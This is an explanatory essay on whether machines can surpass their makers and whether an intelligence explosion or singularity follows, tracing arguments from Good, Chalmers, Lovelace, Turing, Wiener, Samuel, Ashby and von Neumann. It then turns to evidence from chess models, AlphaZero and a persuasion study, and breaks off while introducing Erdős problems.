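# Whether Machines Can Exceed Their Makers, and Whether Technological Trends Point to a Singularity

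## What is being claimed when people say machines will exceed their makers?

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence, or technology in general, grows beyond human ability to follow. Most accounts of how it might happen start from a more modest claim, that people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Someone could accept this claim and still doubt that a singularity would follow, but writers often don't separate the two. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, for example, finds no principle that would rule out a machine more intelligent than any person alive, and a few sentences later discusses machines that raise their own intelligence.

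The idea is older than the electronic computer. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) cites the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 article "Darwin among the Machines" as a forerunner. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its standard form in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a book in 2005. Academic philosophers mostly avoided the subject. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted this in *The Singularity* and set out the argument premise by premise.

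### Exceeding whom, and at what

A machine can exceed a person at one task. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than the engineer who designed it, and this causes no alarm. In a line quoted on organism.earth, Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

Exceeding someone at most tasks is a far larger achievement, as when a grown child becomes better than her parents at nearly everything they do. Exceeding someone at designing machines is narrower, but it matters more for the singularity. An apprentice clockmaker who designs better clocks than his master will improve the clocks even if he is hopeless with money. Chalmers shows that the argument for a runaway can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity that rises together with the ability to create systems that have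 more of it, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate. He regards it as an open question whether other abilities, such as skill at science or at making peace, would rise along with programming.

The claim may also be about speed. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubts that a dog's mind running very fast would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He calls a mind that only runs faster than ours "weakly" superhuman and reserves "strong" superhumanity for one that is better in kind. Chalmers likewise does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

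The meaning of "maker" also varies. It can mean the individual designer, as when a hobbyist writes a draughts program and then loses to it. It can mean the best human at the task, as when a chess program beats the world champion. It can also mean the whole of science and industry. No single person could make a mobile phone starting from ore and sand, so a machine that outdid the phone's "maker" in this sense would have to outdo miners, chemists, chip designers and factories together.

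A machine cleverer than every individual engineer might still design worse machines than the industry that produced it. One reply is that machines can be copied. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 model Sandberg reviews, measured progress by the size of the whole computer science community, including both people and machines, and noted that copying a trained machine would spread the high cost of training the first one. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* instead considers how much of industry the machines would have to take over, depending on whether runaway progress needs only better software, better chip technology as well, or also improvements in chip production. Forethought expects automation to reach software first and chip production last. Chip production is also the slowest of the three to feed back into further progress, since it requires new factories.

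### Four senses of "singularity"

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and reports that some critics want to drop the term. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, people working on AI alignment no longer use the term much. Most of the debate concerns four of these meanings.

Good's claim is that there will be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, which design better ones again. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already argues that once a good enough machine starts designing a better one, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Chalmers treats this as the core sense of "singularity".

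Vinge's claim is about foresight. He describes a point at which "our models must be discarded", because what happens next depends on minds greater than those making the predictions. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this early, as an opaque wall across the future. Besides machines that people build from scratch, he lists large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as possible routes to such minds.

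Kurzweil (2005) emphasizes accelerating change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects humans to merge with the technology they have made rather than be left behind by it. He bases this forecast on a long record of what he takes to be exponential progress. A short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) divides this position into two claims. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates. The strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which make prediction possible.

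The remaining sense of "singularity" is the mathematical one, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Chalmers adapts an example from Yudkowsky. Suppose machines do the design work, and computing speed doubles after every two years of that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so speed passes every finite level within that time. Chalmers acknowledges that this is physically impossible. Sandberg doubts that more than a few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, and he complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Good's intelligence explosion could stop at a very high but finite level and still be an explosion.

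These disputes involve three kinds of growth curve. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage per unit of time and is finite at every date. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth, then levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's singularity involves exponential growth, and he says growth rates will "remain finite", however steep they look to people living through them.

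### Good's argument, step by step

The classic statement is a few sentences long. It comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers usually date to 1965. A book excerpt on Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". With the steps that Chalmers supplies, it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
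2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed this machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to each one after that.
6. If every machine does what it is able to do, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Step 1 is a forecast, and all the other steps depend on it. The reasoning in steps 3 and 4 is stronger than it looks. If the machine can produce a better design than any that people can, and people designed the machine, then it can design a machine better than itself. But this works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. Good compares his machine with any single person, however clever, while the designer in step 4 may be an entire industry. Step 5 is much weaker because it assumes that more intelligence always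 brings proportionately more skill at designing intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but Chalmers and Kurzweil both end their quotations just before it.

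### Chalmers's version and where it can fail

Chalmers replaces the single leap to ultraintelligence with a ladder. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
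2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be close to empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

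For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. Premise 2 depends on how the first AI is created. It holds if the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible. Ordinary human reproduction is not, and neither is copying a brain on its own, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Premise 3 restates Good's reasoning as an induction in which each machine produces a significantly more intelligent successor, for as many generations as AI++ requires.

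Setting the argument out this way shows what each objection has to deny.

| Part of the argument | Objections that attack it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: there will be AI | The brain is not a machine, or no computer can reproduce what it does; a machine that behaves intelligently may still lack a mind |
| Premise 2: from AI to AI+ | A made thing cannot surpass its maker; a system cannot gain knowledge that it was not given; human intelligence already lies at or near a limit |
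| Premise 3: from AI+ to AI++ | Theorems about computation put a ceiling on self-improvement; a system cannot know that its successor is better; each improvement makes the next one harder |
| "Absent defeaters" | Disasters, shortage of resources, deliberate prevention, or systems not disposed to build successors |

Some objections also apply to premises in other rows. For instance, if no system can gain knowledge that it was not given, premises 2 and 3 both fail.

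The best-known attacks on premise 1 come from philosophers. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets Searle's point aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, arguing that a system producing superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. He replies to Lucas, and to others who deny that the brain works like a computer, that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer either. He is more concerned about diminishing returns in premise 3, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he thinks the most likely failure is that people or machines will choose not to continue.

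Rising trends are not in the table. They bear on the timing, the "before long" and the "soon after", but Chalmers distrusts them even for that. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and extrapolating hardware speed would not supply those.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Every machine could be more intelligent than its maker without an intelligence explosion, if the gains shrink quickly enough. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series in which the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the machine it builds is 5 percent more intelligent again, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The series never ends, yet no machine in it is ever 22 percent more intelligent than the original designers, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … converges to about 1.21.

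Overtaking does not require acceleration either. Sandberg describes a model from Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it passes the human level. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it, so this would feel like a sudden leap even though machines had kept improving at the same rate.

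Conversely, a trend can rise steeply without any machine designing another. The economist Michael Kremer built a model, also in Sandberg's review, in which a larger population produces more inventions and the inventions allow a still larger population. This feedback produces hyperbolic growth, in which population and technology both approach infinity at a finite date, but people do all the inventing. If the world followed such a curve for a while, that would not be evidence that any machine had come close to matching its makers.

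Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other. Sandberg thinks that historical data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting a curve to the past assumes that the process is already under way, and Good's process begins only when machines become better than people at designing machines. A machine that outdid every human being would establish AI+ but would not show how large the next step would be.

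## Must a made thing be less capable than its maker?

People doubted that a creation could surpass its creator long before anyone built a computer. The classic basis for this doubt is a principle from René Descartes's Third Meditation (1641), that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. In his example, a stone can begin to exist only if whatever produces it already contains everything in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists, because he found in himself the idea of an infinite being and did not think a finite being could have been its source. The principle also seems to imply that people cannot give a machine more intelligence than they have.

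The argument from design uses the same thought in reverse, inferring from the order in a thing that its maker has at least as much. William Paley's 1802 version infers a designer from how well the parts of a watch found on a heath work together. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of papers by the English psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, notes in its introduction that this argument relies on the allegedly self-evident truth that no machine can show more design than its designer put into it. In The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly restates the puzzle by asking where the extra intelligence will come from if people are to make intelligences greater than their own.

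Machines that outdo people at physical tasks do not answer him. A crane lifts more than the crew that built it, but its strength comes from the fuel in its engine, and the crew supplied only the arrangement of its parts. Intelligence seems to lie entirely in arrangement, and it is hard to see what fuel could add to that. The argument then has three steps:

1. Whatever makes a machine do the right thing, instead of one of the many wrong ones, must come from somewhere.
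2. It can come only from the machine's maker.
3. So the machine cannot have more of it than its maker had.

Descartes did not need step 2. His principle concerns the "total cause" of a thing. In objections that Marin Mersenne collected, a critic argued that sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, produce flies and plants, which are. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did have one, sun, rain and earth could not be their whole cause. The same reply fits a machine that outdoes its designer, because the designer was not its whole cause. The principle can therefore be true, and the dispute is about what else could contribute to the machine.

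### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace brought the argument to computing in 1843, in her *Notes by the Translator* to an article by L. F. Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces in full, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In the same passage, which Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes at greater length, she did expect the engine to influence science indirectly, but the new ideas would come from people, who would see their mathematics in a new light as they recast it to suit the machine.

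*In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) quotes a harsher judgment from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a machine is "destitute of all originality" and cannot find its own problems or do anything except the one thing its makers designed it to do. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) notes that, on Lovelace's view, even if a machine's output is creative, the credit belongs to the person who created the machine. That may be right, but a machine could still be more capable than the person who gets the credit, just as a runner can be much faster than a coach who deserves much of the credit for the runner's record.

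Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered Lovelace in 1950. He pointed out that her remark is often quoted as saying a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, though she did not write "only". He also thought her evidence justified a judgement only about the machines of her time. Babbage's design for the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed the machine could imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too, given the right program.

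Some critics say that a machine never does anything really new. Turing replied that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. Others say that a machine can never surprise us, but Turing said that machines often surprised him. He thought these critics wrongly assumed that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. For example, the rules of chess determine which openings are sound, but someone who writes down the rules may have no idea which openings those are.

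Surprise by itself proves little, though, because a program can baffle people without being good at anything. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. His proposal about learning is a better answer to Lovelace. He suggested writing a program to match a child's mind, which would be much simpler than one to match an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher would judge the pupil's behaviour but know little about what went on inside.

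A critic can reply that teaching a machine is just an indirect way of programming it. *Computers and Automata* makes this objection about a simple learning program, which could learn only the kinds of thing its programmer had in mind when he wrote it, so that he had still programmed its actions "at one remove". Turing accepted part of this. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes him as saying that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form intended in advance would be a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. Both sides therefore agree that a learning machine counts against Lovelace's claim only if its teacher did not fix the outcome beforehand.

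### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener's main example was a program at IBM that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, work out which weights would have been most closely associated with winning, and adopt them. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, the checkers machine was markedly better than the man who had programmed it. He admitted that it was still weak in the endgame, where it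 kept using a strategy suited to a crowded board. People had also chosen the factors it could consider, though the machine had set the weights itself.

Wiener was worried about control. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but thought they might need years to understand what the machine does in seconds, and by then it would be too late to intervene.

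Arthur Samuel, the programmer whom the machine beat, disagreed. Science printed his reply that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts. He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

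*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune, gives a fuller account of Samuel's position. His program now beat him consistently, but he put this down to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. It used only techniques that people already knew. Samuel expected that machines would one day program other machines and even design more powerful ones, but only after people had shown them how. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine will display.

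Even if this last claim is true, the program could still outplay its author. To write the learning routines, Samuel had to understand something about how to learn from experience, but he did not have to understand checkers well enough to beat the program. He and Wiener agreed on nearly all the facts about the program but disagreed about what counts as "put in." When Samuel said that nothing came out that nobody had put in, he was thinking of the rules for learning, which he had written, while Wiener was thinking of the weights, which Samuel had not written.

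The deeper disagreement is about people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence whom Burck also describes, held that people are programmed too, by their genes at birth and then by experience. If a machine deserves no credit for what it achieves because it was instructed earlier, then Samuel's teachers and ancestors deserve the credit for his checkers program. Samuel saw this implication and thought it absurd, but Newell and Simon accepted it.

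Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. Researchers were already building small learning networks, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which improved its recognition of letters by strengthening successful connections. Samuel thought such machines would advance only as fast as people's understanding of thinking. He was wrong, since engineers now train large neural networks without being able to write down the rules the networks end up following. These engineers are more like Turing's largely ignorant teacher than Samuel's instructor.

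Samuel (1981) returned to the exchange in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, in comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener. He called Wiener's later fears of automation "largely unjustified" and noted that in 1952 Wiener had also been wrong to expect computers to remain severely limited.

### Ashby's stoker

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), Ashby set out to show exactly where the extra capability could come from. He argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing candidates is easy. A child might scribble the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. If each of its 13 symbols could be any of 50 signs, the equation can be written as about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their movements left and right are read as binary digits, produce that string more than a hundred thousand times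 a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he would as readily write that the sum equals 2. As he learns mathematics, he writes fewer equations, and a larger share of them are true.

Ashby then takes up the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select. He compares it with what a medieval engineer might have argued from levers and pulleys, that no machine can amplify a man's power because none gives out more work than he puts in. The premise is correct, yet one stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running. He uses a small amount of energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the coal then releases a large amount as it burns, making steam that turns the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the two amounts need not be equal.

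Selection can also take place in two stages. A gardener chooses one sieve, which then separates out thousands of stones. Company directors choose a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

Ashby measures the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options and each further bit doubles the number of options. Suppose an employer needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. The employer's one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber.

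To automate this, Ashby connects the system that needs a solution to a second system that can come to rest only when a condition set by the designer is met. Until then, the second system keeps disturbing the first. The designer does not need to know what will satisfy the condition. Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat, which had four interacting boxes of electrical components and four needles that had to stay in the centre. Whenever the needles strayed, the machine changed its own internal settings until it found a combination that held them steady. It drew on about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had supplied from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed.

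His 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", applies the idea to chess. The machine takes strategies from a random source, plays them and keeps those that win. The designer only has to be able to recognize checkmate, which even a bad player can do. After enough games, the machine may have a strategy that he could not have invented or beaten.

### Where the information comes from

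Ashby discussed this machine at the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings among the founders of cybernetics. The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that a random source adds no information, and that a machine working through the possibilities systematically would do just as well.

They were right about the random source, and Turing's own illustration of random search happens to support them. His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81. Someone counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st try, while someone guessing at random, without keeping track of earlier guesses, needs about 150 tries on average. Random search has practical advantages, as Turing said, because it needs no record of past attempts and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions, but it provides no information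 about where the solutions are.

This does not refute Ashby, as a small example shows. Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible strategies, and only one beats its designer, who doesn't know which. Identifying that strategy takes ten bits of information. Whether the machine tries the strategies in numerical order or in random order without repeats, it will find the winner after about 500 trials on average. Without the results of the games, it would have no reason to keep one strategy rather than another, whichever order it used, so the ten bits come from those results.

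These results are an external signal, meaning information about right and wrong that comes from outside a system's own outputs. A single win or loss gives at most one bit of information, and Turing made a similar observation about pupils taught only by reward and punishment. But over many games, the machine can learn things from the signal that its designer never knew.

Ashby's earlier examples need the same correction. The stoker did not make the energy in the coal. The employer's one-bit decision could get him a plumber only because a telephone company had printed a directory where the secretary could find Green's number. Selection, like power, can be amplified by drawing on something outside the designer. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* concludes, in discussing the 1952 paper, that the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with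 the environment that sends the machine information. So the principle that an effect cannot exceed its total cause still holds, but it no longer limits the machine to what the human designer had.

A machine that practises only against itself, under its programmer's rules, is a harder case because it may seem to receive nothing from outside. Turing's point about consequences applies here, since the programmer wrote the rules without knowing what follows from them, and the machine works that out. How far a closed system can go in this way is a question for information theory.

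### What the search costs

Ashby knew that a method could work in principle and still be useless. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components, each of which can take any of 100 values. A machine that can test only complete combinations may need up to 100 to the power 1,000 tests, while one that can test each component separately needs at most 100 times 1,000, or 100,000. The minimum is lower still, and the machine reaches it when every yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

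| How the machine can search | Trials or answers needed, at most | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Only complete combinations | 100 to the power 1,000 | A number of years with 1,993 digits |
| One component at a time | 100,000 | A little over a day |
| Every answer halves what is left | About 6,644 | Under two hours |

Faster hardware barely helps in the worst case. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would remove only twelve digits from the number of years needed.

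Ashby gave several reasons why real problems are usually easier than this. People can search a model instead of the real thing, as the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper rather than by searching the sky. Small changes in a design often have small effects, so an aircraft designer can work towards the best wing without testing every shape. Knowledge of similar problems also narrows the search. In one of Ashby's examples, where the solutions lie on a grid, knowing that they are clustered cuts the average search from 3.6 trials to about 2.4.

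He also thought that social and economic systems often divide into parts that one can handle more or less separately, though he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly. His method also needs somewhere to run its trials, and few people would want a machine to test economic policies on a real country until it found one that worked.

Worst-case estimates can be badly wrong. Ashby took a chess position with ten men on each side and six possible moves for each man, and calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. But he multiplied as if all ten men moved at once. A player moves only one man at a time, so there are about 60 options per turn and about 13 million sequences over four turns, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

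Ashby's account still gives sceptics a good deal of support. He accepts that if nothing is known about where the solutions lie, the searcher can only search at random. To do better, it needs a test that identifies good answers and some regularity in the problem, which the designer must build in or the machine must discover. Ashby concluded only that it was "not impossible" that the method would succeed with social and economic problems. He refuted the claim that a machine must be less capable than its designer, but whether a particular machine can overtake its designer at a particular task depends on how much searching it requires and how good the test is.

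### Von Neumann's threshold and evolution

Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated. In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann contrasted them with machines, which usually make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that built another would apparently have to contain a full plan of it as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. This suggests that complexity should fall from each generation of machines to the next.

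He showed that a machine could do the same if it had these parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine from a written description of it;
- a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, C, which has A build the machine, has B copy the description, and puts the copy into the new machine.

If this assembly has a description of A, B and C together, it builds another assembly like itself, including a copy of the description. Von Neumann avoided an endless series of descriptions within descriptions by using the description twice, once as instructions for A to follow and once as plain text for B to copy. If the description also includes another part, D, the assembly builds a successor that has D, even though it has no such part itself. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while machines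 above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

This disproves the idea that something must be lost at every step, but it does not explain where a useful D would come from. Someone has to write the new part of the description, or else it arises through a copying error, and most errors do harm. Paley had already imagined a watch that made other watches, and he thought it would only increase our admiration for whoever designed the first. A more complex successor is also not necessarily more capable than its parent, since the extra parts may do nothing. Von Neumann's threshold concerns construction, and he did not show that intelligence has a similar one.

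Evolution explains where useful parts come from. Mutation varies the description, and survival and reproduction determine which variants last. Ashby saw the closest formal similarity between this process and his machine. Turing compared changes to a child program with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. Nobody has to foresee the result. Humans can do algebra, and they descend from single cells that could not. If the causal principle meant that intelligence can come only from something at least as intelligent, human evolution would refute it, unless some greater intelligence lay behind the process.

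Kelly considers that alternative, in which lesser things only pass on what they receive from something greater, but finds it no help for building a machine. He is also dissatisfied with the evolutionary account, which he describes as getting something from nothing, since natural selection amounts to "the single yes/no of death". Ashby's reasoning removes much of this mystery. Each yes or no is information, and the environment has supplied an enormous number of them over about four billion years. They came from predators, climates and diseases, none of which had to be intelligent.

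Evolution is a weaker counterexample when the claim concerns deliberate design. It had no designer, so it cannot show that a designer can produce something more intelligent than itself. It also took a vast number of organisms and a very long time, and no laboratory could run a search of that size if it had to proceed as blindly. The example is also subject to a selection effect, because creatures able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

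Chalmers argues that designers with foresight should be able to repeat what evolution did without any, but his argument needs some support from engineering. Turing offered a little when he pointed out that an experimenter does not have to wait for random mutations, because if he can trace the cause of a weakness he can probably think of a change that would correct it. Animal breeders are an intermediate case. They choose which animals to mate, and without knowing how to design a horse, they have produced horses that can outrun any breeder. This worked because anyone can see which horse wins a race, but general intelligence is harder to test.

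Kelly also doubts whether humans can invent a mind better than their own. A frog cannot, and a chimpanzee probably cannot either. He suspects that humans may simply be able to imagine such a mind without being able to make it, though they assume they can do both. His best example of a machine that had surpassed its makers was the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he thought even that unconvincing. More recent machines can settle part of this doubt, but they cannot settle another claim Kelly questions, that once a mind is clever enough to make a better one, every possible mind can eventually be made. He writes that four billion years of evolution show that great things can come from lesser ones, but that believing all possible things can come from us is "an act of faith".

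## Have machines outdone the people who made them?

Ashby showed that a machine could outdo its designer, given a good enough test and enough searching. Whether any machine has outdone people depends on the task and on whether it must beat its own designer, the best human at the task, or the organised effort of many people over years. An intelligence explosion would need machines to beat organised effort, because whole companies now build AI systems.

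### Outplaying the designer and the teachers

By about 1960, Samuel's checkers program played better than its designer, using weights it had learned itself, but it was no match for the champions of the day.

That program learned from the results of its games. Language models start by imitating what people have written. A perfect imitator should be exactly as good as whoever it imitates, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models that played chess better than the people they learned from. Each model learned to continue the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being told the rules. The games came from the online server Lichess. One model learned from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, and both reached about 1500. On such scales, a player who is 200 points ahead should score about three points out of four.

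The models did this only when the researchers made them choose their most likely move nearly every time. Suppose many weak players face the same position. Each finds the right move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen different blunders, each equally often. A model that copies these players faithfully also finds the right move 40 percent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move finds it every time, which no player does. In effect, the model's choice is decided by a vote among the players, and the right move wins because their mistakes are split among many different moves.

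Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that only copies its players faithfully cannot outscore the best of them. If the players choose moves with probabilities f₁ to fₖ, the model learns the average, (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k, so its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest. Voting raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

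Voting fails when the players make the same mistakes. If most of them fall into the same trap, the bad move is the most common one, and the model plays it too. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. They also found that, in positions common enough to compare, the moves became less varied as the rating limit rose.

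The makers supplied the players' games and a training method. The model combined what those players knew and played better than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Better than any person

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 relied on chess knowledge that its makers had put in by hand. For AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, the AI company DeepMind supplied the rules of Go, a learning method and a procedure for searching ahead, but no human games and no hand-coded strategy. It played itself nearly five million times in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

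AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game of shogi. In a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero had therefore surpassed both human players and a program that people had spent years refining. But it had done so only at board games, and it could not have written a better learning method than the one DeepMind's engineers gave it.

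Persuasion is harder to judge, since no rule decides who has won. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities, with 18,978 typed conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had discussed only a neutral topic.

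| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About eight hours of paid research, and the choice of topics | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

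The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Across the first two studies, the AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, while the estimate for the most persuasive individual was 9.9. In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

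The researchers had told the models to persuade by giving information but let them choose what to say. The models' advantage seems to come from how much they could say. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

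That is still an advantage over people, just as a calculator's speed is, but it is close to what Vinge called "weakly superhuman." When the researchers asked again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. The study did not test experienced negotiators, politicians, or people talking to someone they already trusted, and a canvasser may do better on a doorstep than at a keyboard. The claim that machines are better than any human is secure for chess and Go, but for persuasion it holds only in typed conversations between strangers, against the kinds of expert the researchers recruited.

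### Problems that mathematicians had left open

An unsolved problem in mathematics comes closer to testing a machine against organised human effort, because everyone who has tried it has failed, often while building on other people's partial results. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 there, of which 652 were unsolved.

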